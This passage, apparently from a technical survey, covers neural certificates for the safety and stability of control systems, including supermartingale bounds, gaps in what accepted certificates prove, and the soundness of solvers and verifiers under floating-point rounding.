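The disturbance limits what can be proved about stability more than what can be proved about safety. For V = x², the Lie derivative is certain to be negative only where |x| is above δ. Closer to 0, the disturbance can push the state outwards faster than the system pulls it back. One can prove that the state ends up in a band slightly wider than δ and stays there, but not that it converges to 0.

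### Model error as a disturbance

The same calculation can also handle errors in a model. Suppose the true equation is x' = −x + 0.3 sin 5x. The sine term is never larger than 0.3 in size, so every trajectory is also a trajectory of x' = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.3, where d is the value of the sine term at each moment. The barrier x² − 1 works for any disturbance smaller than 1 in size, so it proves the original system safe using only the bound on the sine term.

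Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, turned this into a general method. They train a ReLU network N to imitate the dynamics f, and dReal then has to prove that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε at every state x in the region,

where the double bars measure the size of the difference. Every trajectory of the original system then also obeys x' = N(x) + d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, so if this simpler system is safe, the original is safe too. If the original has a disturbance of its own, of size up to δ, the network's error may be at most ε − δ.

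A ReLU network is linear within each of its flat-sided regions, so the replacement follows a different linear system in each region. Abate and colleagues used SpaceEx, a program that encloses all the states such a system can reach within a given time, instead of looking for a barrier certificate. This proved all six test models, which have one to three state variables, safe for between 1 and 2 units of time. Flow*, an established tool that works with the nonlinear equations directly, proved only two of the six safe, though it was faster on both. Two of the models it failed on are not Lipschitz continuous. Fossil 2 assumes Lipschitz continuity, but the neural method doesn't need to because its proof uses only the error bound.

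Replacing a known term with a bounded disturbance loses information. Under x' = −x + 1.2 sin 5x, the barrier x² − 1 is valid because the sine term pushes inwards at x = 1 and x = −1. If we replace the sine term with a disturbance of size up to 1.2, the same barrier fails, because a worst-case proof must allow for an outward push that the sine term never produces at those points.

In the original method, dReal was the bottleneck. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into boxes and approximates f in each box by a linear function with a guaranteed error. A neural-network verifier then only has to compare the network with a linear function. If the result is inconclusive, the program splits the box. Using networks with three layers of 64 neurons, this method certified all ten test models, taking 95 seconds for a spacecraft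 with seven state variables. dReal finished two of the ten within an hour.

The experiments also show that a low average error doesn't guarantee that every prediction is accurate enough. One network predicted the next 50 states of a system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, but the check found 29 starting states where the prediction was off by more than the permitted 0.1. The check proved the 0.1 bound on 99.03% of the region, so a user would know where to trust the network.

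In another test, Mathiesen and colleagues proved that a network with about 67,000 parameters stays within 0.6 of one with 4.2 million. The proof took 89 hours. The large network had learned its dynamics from recorded trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The proof therefore limits only the distance between the two networks. To limit either network's distance from the Lorenz equations, one would need the equations or at least guaranteed bounds on them.

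### A quantity that falls on average

Some systems are unsafe in the worst case but very unlikely to fail. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 0.5 or 1.2, with equal probability. If 1.2 comes up every time, x grows without limit, so no worst-case certificate can prove that x stays below 10. But on average a step multiplies x by 0.85.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. For a function V of the state, this means

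E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ V(x(t)),

where E is the average over the noise in one step, given the present state. If V is also never negative, then for every level λ above 0

chance that V ever reaches λ ≤ V(x(0)) / λ.

This is Ville's inequality. If we freeze V as soon as it reaches λ, the frozen quantity still doesn't rise on average, so its mean never exceeds V(x(0)). After any number of steps, that mean is also at least λ times the probability that V has reached λ, because V is never negative in the remaining cases. The probability is therefore at most V(x(0))/λ after any number of steps, so the same bound holds for all time.

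In the example, V = x is a supermartingale. From x = 1, the chance of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most 0.1.

The function x³ gives a much better bound. Each step multiplies it by 0.125 or 1.728, which averages 0.93, so x³ is a supermartingale too. It starts at 1 and would have to reach 1,000 for x to reach 10, so the chance of x reaching 10 is at most 0.001. The true chance is at least 0.00012, because 13 increases in a row are enough to get x from 1 to 10.

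These probabilities are over the noise, and the bound holds for each starting state separately. This differs from the ε in the previous section, which came from sampling trajectories.

Noise that never dies down often rules out a useful bound for all time. Let x(t+1) = ½x(t) + w, where w follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Given unlimited time, this system will exceed any level with probability 1, since a large enough w is bound to come up eventually. Salamati and colleagues use a certificate with a time limit for such cases. B is never negative, at most 1 at the starting states and at least λ at the unsafe ones, and its expected value may rise by at most c per step. Then

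chance of staying safe for H steps ≥ 1 − (1 + cH)/λ.

If the system starts with |x| ≤ ½ and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2, we can take B = 4x². This gives λ = 16 and c = 0.04, so the chance of staying safe for 100 steps is at least 0.69. With B = 16x⁴, λ rises to 256 and c falls to about 0.006, which raises the bound to 0.99.

### Training a supermartingale

In both examples, the better function is flatter near 0 and steeper further from it. Neural networks are a natural template for functions that stay low where the system usually is and rise sharply near the unsafe states.

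The loop of training and checking is the same as in Fossil 2, but the verifier has to bound the average of V at the next state, taken over the noise, for every current state. It can do this by dividing the range of the noise into pieces, weighting the largest value of V in each piece by the probability of that piece, and adding the results. For example, if the next state is evenly distributed between −1 and 1 and V = x², the true average of V is 0.33. Two equal pieces give an upper bound of 1, four give 0.63 and eight give 0.47. With several sources of noise, the numbers of pieces multiply, and the calculation has to be repeated for each box that covers part of the state space.

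Chatterjee, Žikelić and co-workers published learner-verifier methods of this kind for discrete-time systems in 2023. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, observe that all this partitioning has kept them mostly to systems with few state variables. They themselves work in continuous time, where the system is

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw.

Over a short time h, the state moves by f·h plus a random amount with standard deviation g·√h. With one state variable, the expected rate of change of V is

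(slope of V) · f + ½ g² · (second derivative of V).

The first term is the Lie derivative. The second appears because the effects of random steps in opposite directions don't cancel where V is curved. For V = x², a step of 0.1 either way from x = 1 changes V from 1 to 1.21 or 0.81, which average 1.01. ReLU networks have no usable second derivative, so the certificate needs smooth activation functions.

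The property that Kong and colleagues certify is to reach a goal before touching the unsafe set, which surrounds the safe region. Their certificate is a function V with a number β such that

- V ≥ 0 everywhere in the region under study,
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V ≥ β at every unsafe state,
- the expected rate of change of V is below 0 at every state outside the goal and the unsafe set.

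The system then reaches the goal first with probability at least 1 − 1/β. By Ville's inequality, the chance that V ever climbs to β is at most 1/β. Since V cannot keep falling on average indefinitely, the system can't stay outside both sets forever. Abate notes in his overview of these proof rules that such a certificate combines inequalities like Ville's, which show that the system avoids the unsafe set, with convergence theorems, which show that it reaches the goal.

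For dx = −x dt + x dw, the expected rate of change of V = x² is −2x² + x² = −x². If the system starts with |x| ≤ 1 and |x| ≥ 5 is unsafe, β is 25. So with probability at least 0.96, the state comes within 0.1 of the origin before it becomes unsafe.

Kong and colleagues build the loss from guaranteed bounds on every cell of a partition, as in the set-based training of the section on larger systems, so a loss of 0 is a proof. They compared this with the earlier method of Neustroev and co-workers, which trains first and verifies afterwards. Both had to certify a probability of 0.95. Apart from a pendulum, all the systems in the table are versions of geometric Brownian motion, a linear system whose noise grows with the state:

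| System | State variables | Neustroev and co-workers | Bounds during training | Sampling, a million states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s | 423 s | 30 s |
| Brownian | 2 | 54 s | 14 s | 92 s |
| Brownian | 3 | out of memory | 640 s | 93 s |
| Brownian | 4 | not run | 1.2 hours | 31 s |
| Brownian | 5 | not run | 32 hours | 31 s |
| Brownian | 10 | not run | not run | 94 s |

The last column comes from a different method with a weaker guarantee. It fixes every layer of the network except the last, then uses a linear program to choose the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at a million sampled states. For ten state variables, it returned a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994. The sampling proves, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but about 0.01% of the region. But the 0.999994 follows only if they also hold on the remainder, which nobody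 has checked. The 0.95 for five state variables is a stronger result because it is proved.

Training the certificate and controller together also worked for systems with two or three state variables. The hardest system was a model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which has to go from near-hover to forward flight. Finding a controller and a proof at 0.95 took 23 hours. Every simulated run succeeded.

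Researchers are also loosening the conditions a certificate must meet. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a more general certificate that also covers finite time limits. An earlier supermartingale certificate is the special case with no time limit and no slack in the conditions.

### Requirements with several stages

Fossil 2 cannot certify "visit A, then B". The standard tool for such requirements is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress. Here it would start in state 0, move to state 1 when the system enters A, and to state 2 when the system then enters B. One then looks for a certificate over pairs of system state and automaton state. Programs can build such automata from formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

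Until 2025, supermartingale certificates could prove only that requirements of this general kind hold with probability 1. Two groups then extended them to other probabilities. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety function to bound the chance that the system leaves a certain set, and a liveness function to show that the system keeps making progress as long as it stays there.

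One of their examples is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a number drawn evenly from −2 to 1, so the walk drifts downwards by 0.5 on average. If it ever passes 100, it stops there. The requirement is to be at or below 0 again and again, forever. The safety function is (5/16)x − 9. It starts below −8, falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its change in any one step lies within an interval of length 1. For functions whose steps are limited in this way, a sharper inequality than Ville's applies. The chance of ever reaching 0 is at most

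exp(8 · (−8) · (5/32) / 1²) = exp(−10), or about 0.00005.

The function is 0 at x = 28.8, so the walk has a probability above 0.9999 of never reaching that point. The liveness function cannot become negative, and it falls by 0.375 per step on average whenever the walk is above 0, so the walk must keep returning to 0 or below unless it first goes past 28.8.

Henzinger and colleagues certified 11 such tasks at 0.9999, in 0.35 to 172 seconds. All are walks with a single state variable, and the certificates are linear functions, not neural networks.

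*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) proves that, for a large class of requirements, some suitable set always brings such a bound as close to the true probability as one likes. In its example, a gambler starts with 10 and in each round wins 1 with probability 0.51 or loses 1 with probability 0.49. The chance of eventual ruin is 0.6703. A certificate for this event needs a cap on the fortune, because a function that falls towards guaranteed ruin can exist only while the fortune is bounded. The certified lower bound on the chance of ruin is 0.62 with a cap of 50, 0.66 with a cap of 100 and 0.6702 with a cap of 200. The proof shows only that a suitable set exists, and a search with a fixed template may still miss it.

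Proving the opposite requirement also gives an upper bound on the chance of meeting the original one. For a gambler who starts with 50 and must eventually stay above 100 without ever dropping below 10, the lower and upper bounds are 0.80 and 0.81.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, found a possible shortcut to a certificate through reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by maximising rewards. Its value function estimates the total future reward from each state, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1. Suppose the system earns 1 per step once it has reached a goal that it never leaves, and γ is 0.9. The goal is then worth 10, and a state n steps away is worth 10 · 0.9ⁿ. Subtracting the value from 10 gives a function that is 0 at the goal and falls with every step towards it, as a certificate must. They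 prove that, with suitable rewards, this works for general temporal requirements if the controller satisfies them with probability 1 and a single upper bound holds for all the expected waiting times.

The tests used finite grid worlds, where the value function can be computed exactly. A neural network would only approximate it. In the example, a step from 50 steps away lowers the function by 0.006, so with an approximation error of 0.01 the network's output might not decrease. The trained function would still need a full check.

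### What the probability takes for granted

All the worked bounds above assume a known noise distribution, and the tighter bound in the example with factors 0.5 and 1.2 depends more heavily on that assumption. The chance of an increase there was one half. V = x remains a supermartingale as long as that chance is at most 71%, but V = x³ does so only up to 55%. If increases really occur 60% of the time, the bound of 0.001 from x³ is no longer justified, while the bound of 0.1 from x still is.

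The noise in one step must also be independent of the noise in earlier steps, unless the state includes whatever connects them. Suppose one coin toss at the start sets every factor to 0.5 or every factor to 1.2. Each step alone still has an even chance of an increase, but half of all runs now pass 10 after 13 steps, which exceeds the certificate's bound of one in ten. Wind behaves somewhat like this, since a gust lasts longer than one controller time step. Making wind strength a state variable with its own random changes solves the problem, but it adds a dimension and requires a model of how gusts build up and fade.

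Salamati and colleagues do not assume a known distribution and instead estimate the averages from repeated samples at each state. Their result therefore has a confidence level for the data as well as a probability for the noise. They still assume that the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. A worst-case certificate needs neither of these two assumptions, so gusts may be correlated in any way. However, someone has to supply the limit δ, and the proof does not cover even a single gust above it.

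## When the solver accepts a certificate, what is still unproved?

Even if the solver makes no mistakes and the equations describe the machine exactly, an accepted certificate can prove less than the name of the property suggests. The property concerns whole trajectories, but the solver checks conditions on a bounded set of states, and for stability that set often excludes a small region around the equilibrium.

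### Trajectories that leave the checked domain

In the system

x' = −y,  y' = x,

every trajectory circles the origin anticlockwise. Suppose a user asks about safety and sets the domain to the rectangle with x between −2 and 2 and y between 0.1 and 2. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.05 around (−1, 0.2), and the unsafe states form a disc of the same size around (1, 0.2). The candidate is B = x.

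B is at most −0.95 on the starting states and at least 0.95 on the unsafe ones. Its Lie derivative is −y, which is at most −0.1 everywhere in the rectangle. All the barrier conditions hold, so a correct solver has to accept B.

But the system is unsafe. The trajectory from (−1, 0.2) leaves the rectangle through the bottom after 0.1 units of time, passes below the origin and re-enters on the right. After 3.54 units, the rotation has carried the whole starting disc onto the unsafe disc. The trajectories cross the line where B = 0 below the rectangle, where B is rising and the solver has checked nothing.

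The safety theorem in the companion paper by Edwards and colleagues doesn't exclude this case. It says that, given a closed and bounded domain X, an initial set inside it and a barrier certificate, no trajectory from the initial set ever becomes unsafe. The proof applies Nagumo's theorem to the set of states in X with B ≤ 0. (The printed proof has the Lie derivative of B in place of B, evidently a slip.) Nagumo's theorem requires that the dynamics not point outwards anywhere on the set's border. In the example, the set is the left half of the rectangle, and the barrier condition covers only one of its four sides, the line x = 0. Along the bottom side, y' = x is negative, so the dynamics point out of the set and the theorem doesn't apply.

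The safety theorem is true if no trajectory ever leaves X. The paper can be read as assuming this, because it introduces X as the set the state belongs to, but the solver's formula doesn't test it. Without the assumption, an accepted barrier proves only that no trajectory from the initial set becomes unsafe before it leaves X.

The difference matters for at least one published test problem, the nine-state system from the comparison by Kranzlmüller and colleagues. Its first variable grows at a rate of at least 0.976, and the region under study is only 0.6 wide, so every trajectory leaves the region within about 0.6 units of time. A barrier checked only on that region does not cover anything that happens later.

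A linear barrier on a bounded domain cannot by itself prove that trajectories stay inside the domain. From any state where B ≤ 0, one can follow a straight line along which B doesn't rise until it reaches the border, so B ≤ 0 somewhere on the border too. Edwards and colleagues used linear networks for their eight-state problem and for Barr1. Such a barrier still proves safety for all time if its Lie derivative is also negative at the zeros of B outside the domain. The weighted sum that solves the eight-state linear system by hand meets this condition, but someone would have to check it separately for a trained network.

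The general remedy is to require B > 0 on the whole border of the domain. A trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 would then have to cross the surface B = 0 inside the domain before leaving, which the barrier condition prevents. "Reach while avoid" and the two properties that extend it already include such a condition, because everything outside the safe set S is unsafe by their definitions.

| Property | What keeps trajectories in the domain |
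|---|---|
| Stability | nothing, unless they start in a sublevel set inside the domain |
| Region of attraction | the sublevel set of V, if it lies inside the domain |
| Safety | nothing |
| Stable while avoid | the sublevel set of V, if it lies inside the domain |
| Reach while avoid | V > 0 on the border of S, until they reach the goal |
| Reach and stay while avoid | V > 0 on the border of S, then V > β on the border of F |
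| Reach-avoid-remain | V > 0 on the border of S, then B > 0 on the border of F |

In "stable while avoid", the function V completes the proof with B, because trajectories that stay in the sublevel set of V also stay in the domain. A user who wants only safety can guard against trajectories leaving the domain by adding a strip along its edge to the unsafe set. In the rotation example, every function would then correctly fail.

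A similar gap arises in discrete time when a single step carries the state out of the domain to a point where B is negative, because the solver has not checked the step after that. The discrete-time check by Yang and colleagues avoids this by requiring the next state to be in the box.

### Regions of attraction that are too large

A region-of-attraction claim fails in the same way if the sublevel set sticks out of the domain. The earlier example of an ellipse that extends beyond a disc was harmless, because every trajectory of that system converges anyway. The following system is less forgiving:

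x' = −x + ¼x³ + 6y,  y' = −y.

Let the domain be the disc of radius 1 and take V = x² + 16y². Its Lie derivative is

V' = −2x² + ½x⁴ + 12xy − 32y².

On the disc, x⁴ is at most x², so V' is at most −1.5(x − 4y)² − 8y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. V is therefore a Lyapunov function on the disc, and the origin is stable.

Now let the initial set be a small disc around (0, 0.9). Every state in the domain has V ≤ 16, so β = 16 satisfies the formal definition of the certificate, which covers only the part of the sublevel set inside the domain. But the trajectory from (0, 0.9) doesn't converge. The term 6y drives x upwards, and the state leaves the domain after about 0.13 units of time. Before time 0.6 it passes x = 2, where the cubic term begins to outweigh −x, after which x grows without limit.

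V proves convergence only from the ellipse V ≤ 1, the largest sublevel set that fits in the disc. The ellipse extends just 0.25 above and below the origin.

Chang and colleagues include the missing condition in their definition, where a level set gives a region of attraction only if the domain contains all of it. They also warn that the Lyapunov conditions alone don't ensure safety, because the state may travel a long way before it returns. Edwards and colleagues describe a stricter check than the one in their formal definition, in which the solver has to confirm the Lyapunov conditions over the entire level set. A tool that follows this description rejects the claim in the example, because the state (3, 0) has V = 9, so it belongs to the level set, and V' is positive there (22.5).

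The plain stability property has no level to check. Given the same system and the same V, a correct tool reports that the origin is stable. Edwards and colleagues note in the tool paper that the domain "implicitly impacts the verified region of attraction". But the domain is not itself that region, and a user who assumes it is will be wrong about the point (0, 0.9).

The remaining step is to have the solver check whether any state on the border of the domain has V ≤ β. If none does, no trajectory that starts in the domain with V ≤ β can leave. This holds even if V drops below β again far outside the domain, as a network of tanh neurons may well do, because a trajectory would have to cross the border to get there.

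### Falling, or merely not rising

Stability claims also depend on what happens close to the equilibrium. The introductory example in both tool papers is a good test:

x' = y − x³,  y' = −x.

The sample configuration asks for a quadratic Lyapunov function on the whole disc of radius 1, with Z3 as the solver. The first section showed that no quadratic can satisfy the strict conditions. A slightly longer calculation shows how close they come. For V = px² + qxy + ry²,

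V' = −qx² + 2(p − r)xy + qy² − 2px⁴ − qx³y.

Near the origin, the second-order terms of V' dominate. The coefficients of x² and y² are −q and q, so if q is not 0, these terms are positive along one of the axes. If q is 0 but p and r differ, they are positive in two opposite quadrants. Otherwise V is a multiple of x² + y², and V' is −2px⁴, which is never positive but is 0 on the whole y-axis.

According to Tedrake, if V' is never positive, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay as close to it as one likes. If V' is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, they also converge to it. With V' = −2x⁴, only the first conclusion follows directly.

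LaSalle's theorem gives the stronger one. Suppose trajectories cannot leave some closed and bounded set, and V never increases along them there. Then every trajectory in the set approaches the states from which the system can stay at V' = 0 forever. In the example, V' is 0 on the y-axis. At a state (0, y), x' equals y, so the trajectory leaves the axis immediately unless y is 0. The origin is therefore the only such state, and every trajectory in the disc converges to it.

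A solver could check this argument here by looking for a state other than the origin where x and x' are both 0. In general the step is harder to automate, because the states with V' = 0 can form a complicated shape and a trajectory might stay in some part of it. Ruling that out requires reasoning about trajectories, which certificates are meant to avoid. None of Fossil 2's seven certificates uses LaSalle's theorem.

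The pseudocode in the tool paper, which Edwards and colleagues repeat in their latest paper, counts any state where V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0 as a violation, so it requires strict decrease. It makes no exception for the origin, where V and V' are both 0, so taken literally it would reject every candidate. Working code must therefore treat at least the origin differently. If the origin is the only exception, the introductory example cannot succeed as configured.

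If a version of the code searched only for counterexamples with V' > 0, exact multiples of x² + y² would pass, and rounding the coefficients might produce one. But it would also accept x² + y² for x' = y, y' = −x, whose trajectories circle the origin forever. Users can check which inequality their copy tests by running that system with squaring neurons and Z3. If the tool reports convergence, it is testing the weaker condition, V' ≤ 0.

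### The hole around the origin

With dReal, the user always has to leave a small region around the equilibrium out of the check. This region has a radius of 0.01 in the tool paper's controller example and in the sample configuration on OXCAV's project page. Edwards and colleagues call the resulting guarantee ε-stability.

The hole is large enough to change the answer for the introductory example. Add a small mixed term to the function that nearly worked:

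V = x² + y² − 2βxy,

V' = −2x⁴ + 2β(x² − y²) + 2βx³y.

On the y-axis, V' is now −2βy², which is negative. On the x-axis, it is 2x²(β − x²), which is negative only where x² is above β. If β is slightly below r², where r is the radius of the hole, V rises on the x-axis only inside the hole. With r = 0.01 and β = 0.00009, for example, V satisfies both Lyapunov inequalities everywhere between radius 0.01 and radius 1, although it rises on the x-axis within 0.0095 of the origin.

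The margin for error is very small. At (0.01, 0), V' is about −2 × 10⁻⁹, so dReal is sure to accept the function only if its tolerance is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Rounding the coefficients to three decimals would remove the mixed term.

Such a certificate still limits where trajectories end up. V decreases outside the hole, and on any closed ring there it decreases at no less than some fixed rate. So if a trajectory starts in a sublevel set inside the disc, V falls in finite time to the highest value it takes in the hole and never rises above that value again. In the example, the state then stays within 0.010001 of the origin, a disc barely larger than the hole.

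The certificate doesn't prove that the state converges to the origin, or even that the origin attracts anything. To see this, change the first equation by a tiny amount:

x' = y − x³ + 0.00002x,  y' = −x.

The function x² + y² − 0.0001xy passes the same check on the ring from 0.01 to 1. But the rate of change of x² + y² is now 2x²(0.00002 − x²), which is never negative when |x| is below 0.0044. Close to the origin, the distance from it never shrinks, so no trajectory converges to it except the one that starts there. The others end up circling it at a distance of about 0.005. The check with a hole therefore accepts a quadratic for this system, which doesn't converge to the origin, as well as for the earlier one, which does.

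Whether this matters depends on the machine and the units. Chang and colleagues argue that states in such a tiny ball correspond to physically insignificant disturbances. That is surely right for a drone that hovers within a centimetre of its target. But a radio antenna that points 0.01 radians off target misses a satellite 36,000 km away by 360 km. The user chooses the radius, and any statement of what the certificate proves should include it.

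For many systems, a separate argument can show that V also falls inside the ball removed around the origin. In the mass-on-a-spring example worked by hand, V' was −(x² + y²). Adding terms of third or higher order to the equations of motion changes V' by an amount that shrinks faster than the square of the distance, so V still falls close enough to the origin. An engineer can calculate how close that is and check that this neighbourhood covers the removed ball. This doesn't work for the introductory example, because without its cubic term it is a pure rotation. Edwards and colleagues point out that with Z3 the ball doesn't need to be removed.

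Even a proof of full convergence doesn't bound how long convergence takes. In the introductory example, the squared distance from the origin falls at the rate 2x⁴. Over one turn around the origin, x⁴ averages about ⅜ of the fourth power of the distance, so the reciprocal of the squared distance grows by about ¾ per unit of time. Getting from distance 1 to distance 0.01 therefore takes roughly 13,000 units of time, or 2,100 turns.

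### Why a failed search proves nothing

An accepted certificate is sufficient to prove that a system has a property. Converse theorems state that if a system has the property, then a certificate exists. Edwards and colleagues cite several such theorems for Lyapunov functions and barriers.

The standard construction for systems that converge exponentially fast is easy to describe. Define V(x) as the squared distance from the origin, added up over the whole trajectory that starts at x. As the state moves along, the part of the total that lies behind it drops out, so V falls at exactly the rate of the current squared distance. For the spring, this gives

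V = 1.5x² + xy + y²,

the same function that the run by hand arrived at. From (1, 0), for example, the total is 1.5.

The construction proves that a Lyapunov function exists but does little to help find one. Adding up the squared distance requires knowing the trajectories, and a certificate is meant to make that unnecessary. Linear systems like the spring are an exception, because ordinary algebra gives the total.

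For barriers, the converse results require the safety margin discussed in the first section, which the motionless system x' = 0 lacks. Even when a theorem guarantees that a suitable smooth function exists, the chosen network may be unable to represent one. In the introductory example, for instance, no quadratic works.

Training can also miss a certificate that the network can represent. In the published tests, some runs failed to prove properties that other runs with the same network proved, so a failed run alone was no reason to think the property false.

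Each counterexample that the solver returns during the search is a state where a particular candidate certificate violates a condition. Trajectories from the initial set may never reach that state, so the counterexample is not evidence against the property.

A single trajectory that starts in the initial set and becomes unsafe disproves safety. Edwards and colleagues note that such a trajectory becomes unsafe in finite time. In the rotation example, simulating 3.54 units of time is enough to disprove the false claim, provided the simulation has guaranteed error bounds. It therefore makes sense to search for unsafe trajectories as well as barriers, since finding either can settle whether the system is safe.

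Simulation is less decisive for stability. A trajectory that is still circling after 10,000 units of time may converge later, as the introductory example does. Disproving convergence requires a separate proof, such as the argument above that trajectories near the origin never get closer to it.

For some systems, neither search succeeds. Under x' = 0, for example, there is no unsafe trajectory and no barrier of the required form, so a user could run both programs in parallel forever without getting an answer.

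## Can the solver and the deployed arithmetic be trusted?

Verification programs have accepted false claims, and rounding can make a deployed controller behave differently from the one in the proof. Tests suggest that both problems are uncommon in ordinary use, and a certificate with some slack tolerates rounding well.

For an accepted certificate to apply to the running system, all of these must be correct:

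- the solver's code, which must never return "unsatisfiable" when a violating state exists,
- the translation of the trained networks into a formula,
- the solver's copy of the dynamics, which the user may have written separately from the training copy,
- the arithmetic of the machine that runs the controller.

The functions V and B are needed only for the proof and never have to run on the machine, so only rounding in the controller can affect the running system.

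The translation deserves more attention than it gets. If Fossil 2's translator rounds the controller's weights before the check, the machine has to run the rounded controller, because the proof covers only that one. File formats can also cause problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's original specification format had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. A version with a formal grammar came out in 2026.

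### Wrong answers from solvers and verifiers

Developers test SMT solvers by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated formulas. Crashes are easy to spot, but wrong answers are harder to detect. If a solver reports a solution, a tester can check it by substituting it into the formula. The experiments in *Once4All* (2025) did this with options built into Z3 and cvc5. An answer of "unsatisfiable", on which every certificate depends, gives the tester no solution to check. The tester can show that this answer is wrong only by already knowing a solution or by finding one with another solver.

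In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) had a language model label the type of each expression in sample inputs. An ordinary program then swapped expressions for others of the same type, and on average 96% of the resulting inputs were valid. Over six months, they tested 27 programs, including Z3, cvc5 and several compilers, and reported 135 bugs, 128 of them new.

Many solver bugs cannot produce a false proof. Experiments in *ELFuzz* (2025) found five bugs in cvc5: two endless loops, two crashes and a flaw that might let an attacker run commands. Fossil 2's formulas also use only a small part of the solvers' input language, while fuzzers test much more of it. Bug counts are therefore a poor estimate of the risk for one certificate. Checking an accepted polynomial certificate again with a second solver is an easy precaution.

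There is more direct evidence of unsound results from the neural-network verifiers that can replace SMT solvers on larger systems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of one benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Those successes later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from test cases with known answers. In each case, a verifier must decide whether a small change to an input can alter a network's classification. For half of the inputs, one term in the training loss forces a wrong classification at a secret point nearby, and another makes the network robust everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong automated attacks failed to find it. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks, and a verifier that claims robustness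 in any of these cases is wrong.

Marabou's 2023 version returned 29 incorrect results. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used for output-feedback controllers, returned up to 10 each, depending on the settings. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version returned none, though neither could handle two of the networks. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN failed on the same networks because both relied on a library that miscalculated the bounds for certain averaging layers. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct if they share the faulty code. The bug, which the library's developers have since fixed, would not have affected the certificates in earlier sections because none of them has averaging layers.

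The competition has adopted the benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance had a counterexample, so any claim to have proved the property pointed to a bug. The scoring also discourages false claims. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The judges used to allow a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the original conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof.

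### What rounding changes

A computer usually stores a number with about 16 significant digits (double precision) or 7 (single precision) and rounds every result to fit. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the machine works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A neural network adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

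Verifiers normally prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents images for which a verifier had certified that no tiny change could alter the classification, along with tiny changes that did alter it in the running network.

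Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on how they are run. A hidden neuron calculates a sum like the one above, and its result can switch the whole network to wrong answers. One network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision but 0.1% in single precision. Another was right 98% of the time when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but almost never when it handled them one by one. All ten verifier set-ups tested caught the second network, but none caught a switch that reacted to a precision other than the verifier's own.

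Those networks were deliberately sabotaged. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested three ordinary image classifiers in single precision. The only false certificates he found were for changes to the image of about 0.000002 or less. He found none at the usual sizes, between 0.14 and 0.3. He then added a million to every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently.

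### How much error a certificate tolerates

A controller returns a quantity such as a torque, and a tiny error in it changes the motion only slightly, whereas a tiny error in a classifier can change its answer. We can therefore treat rounding in a controller as a small disturbance with a known limit. A certificate remains valid under this disturbance if its conditions hold by a large enough margin.

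For example, suppose the system x' = 0.7x + u, with the controller u = −kx, starts in |x| ≤ ½ and must avoid the unsafe states 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3. The barrier B = x² − 1 has Lie derivative −2(k − 0.7) where B = 0, so it is a valid certificate for any k above 0.7.

With k = 1.7, the closed loop is x' = −x. As the section on disturbances showed, this barrier remains valid for that system under any disturbance smaller than 1. In single precision, rounding changes the input by less than 0.0000003 here, even if the machine also rounds the sensor reading, so the proof also holds for the deployed controller.

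With k = 0.700000001, the Lie derivative is −0.000000002, and an exact solver still accepts the certificate. If the machine stores k in single precision and does the rest of the calculation in double precision, k is rounded to about 0.699999988, and the system that runs is x' = 0.000000012x. Its state grows. The certificate implies that a trajectory from ½ never becomes unsafe, but this one does after about 116 million units of time, or 3.7 years if a unit is one second.

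How much error a certificate tolerates depends on the size of the Lie derivative divided by the slope of B. The Lie derivative alone is not enough, because it changes when B is multiplied by a constant. For k = 1.7, the Lie derivative and the slope are both 2 in size where B equals 0, so the limit is 1. An engineer can treat rounding error like any other disturbance by including a known limit on it in the solver's formula.

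Stability is more delicate, as with any disturbance, because the margin shrinks to 0 at the equilibrium. Murray's trick of adding and cancelling a large constant does real damage there. For x' = x + u, consider the controller

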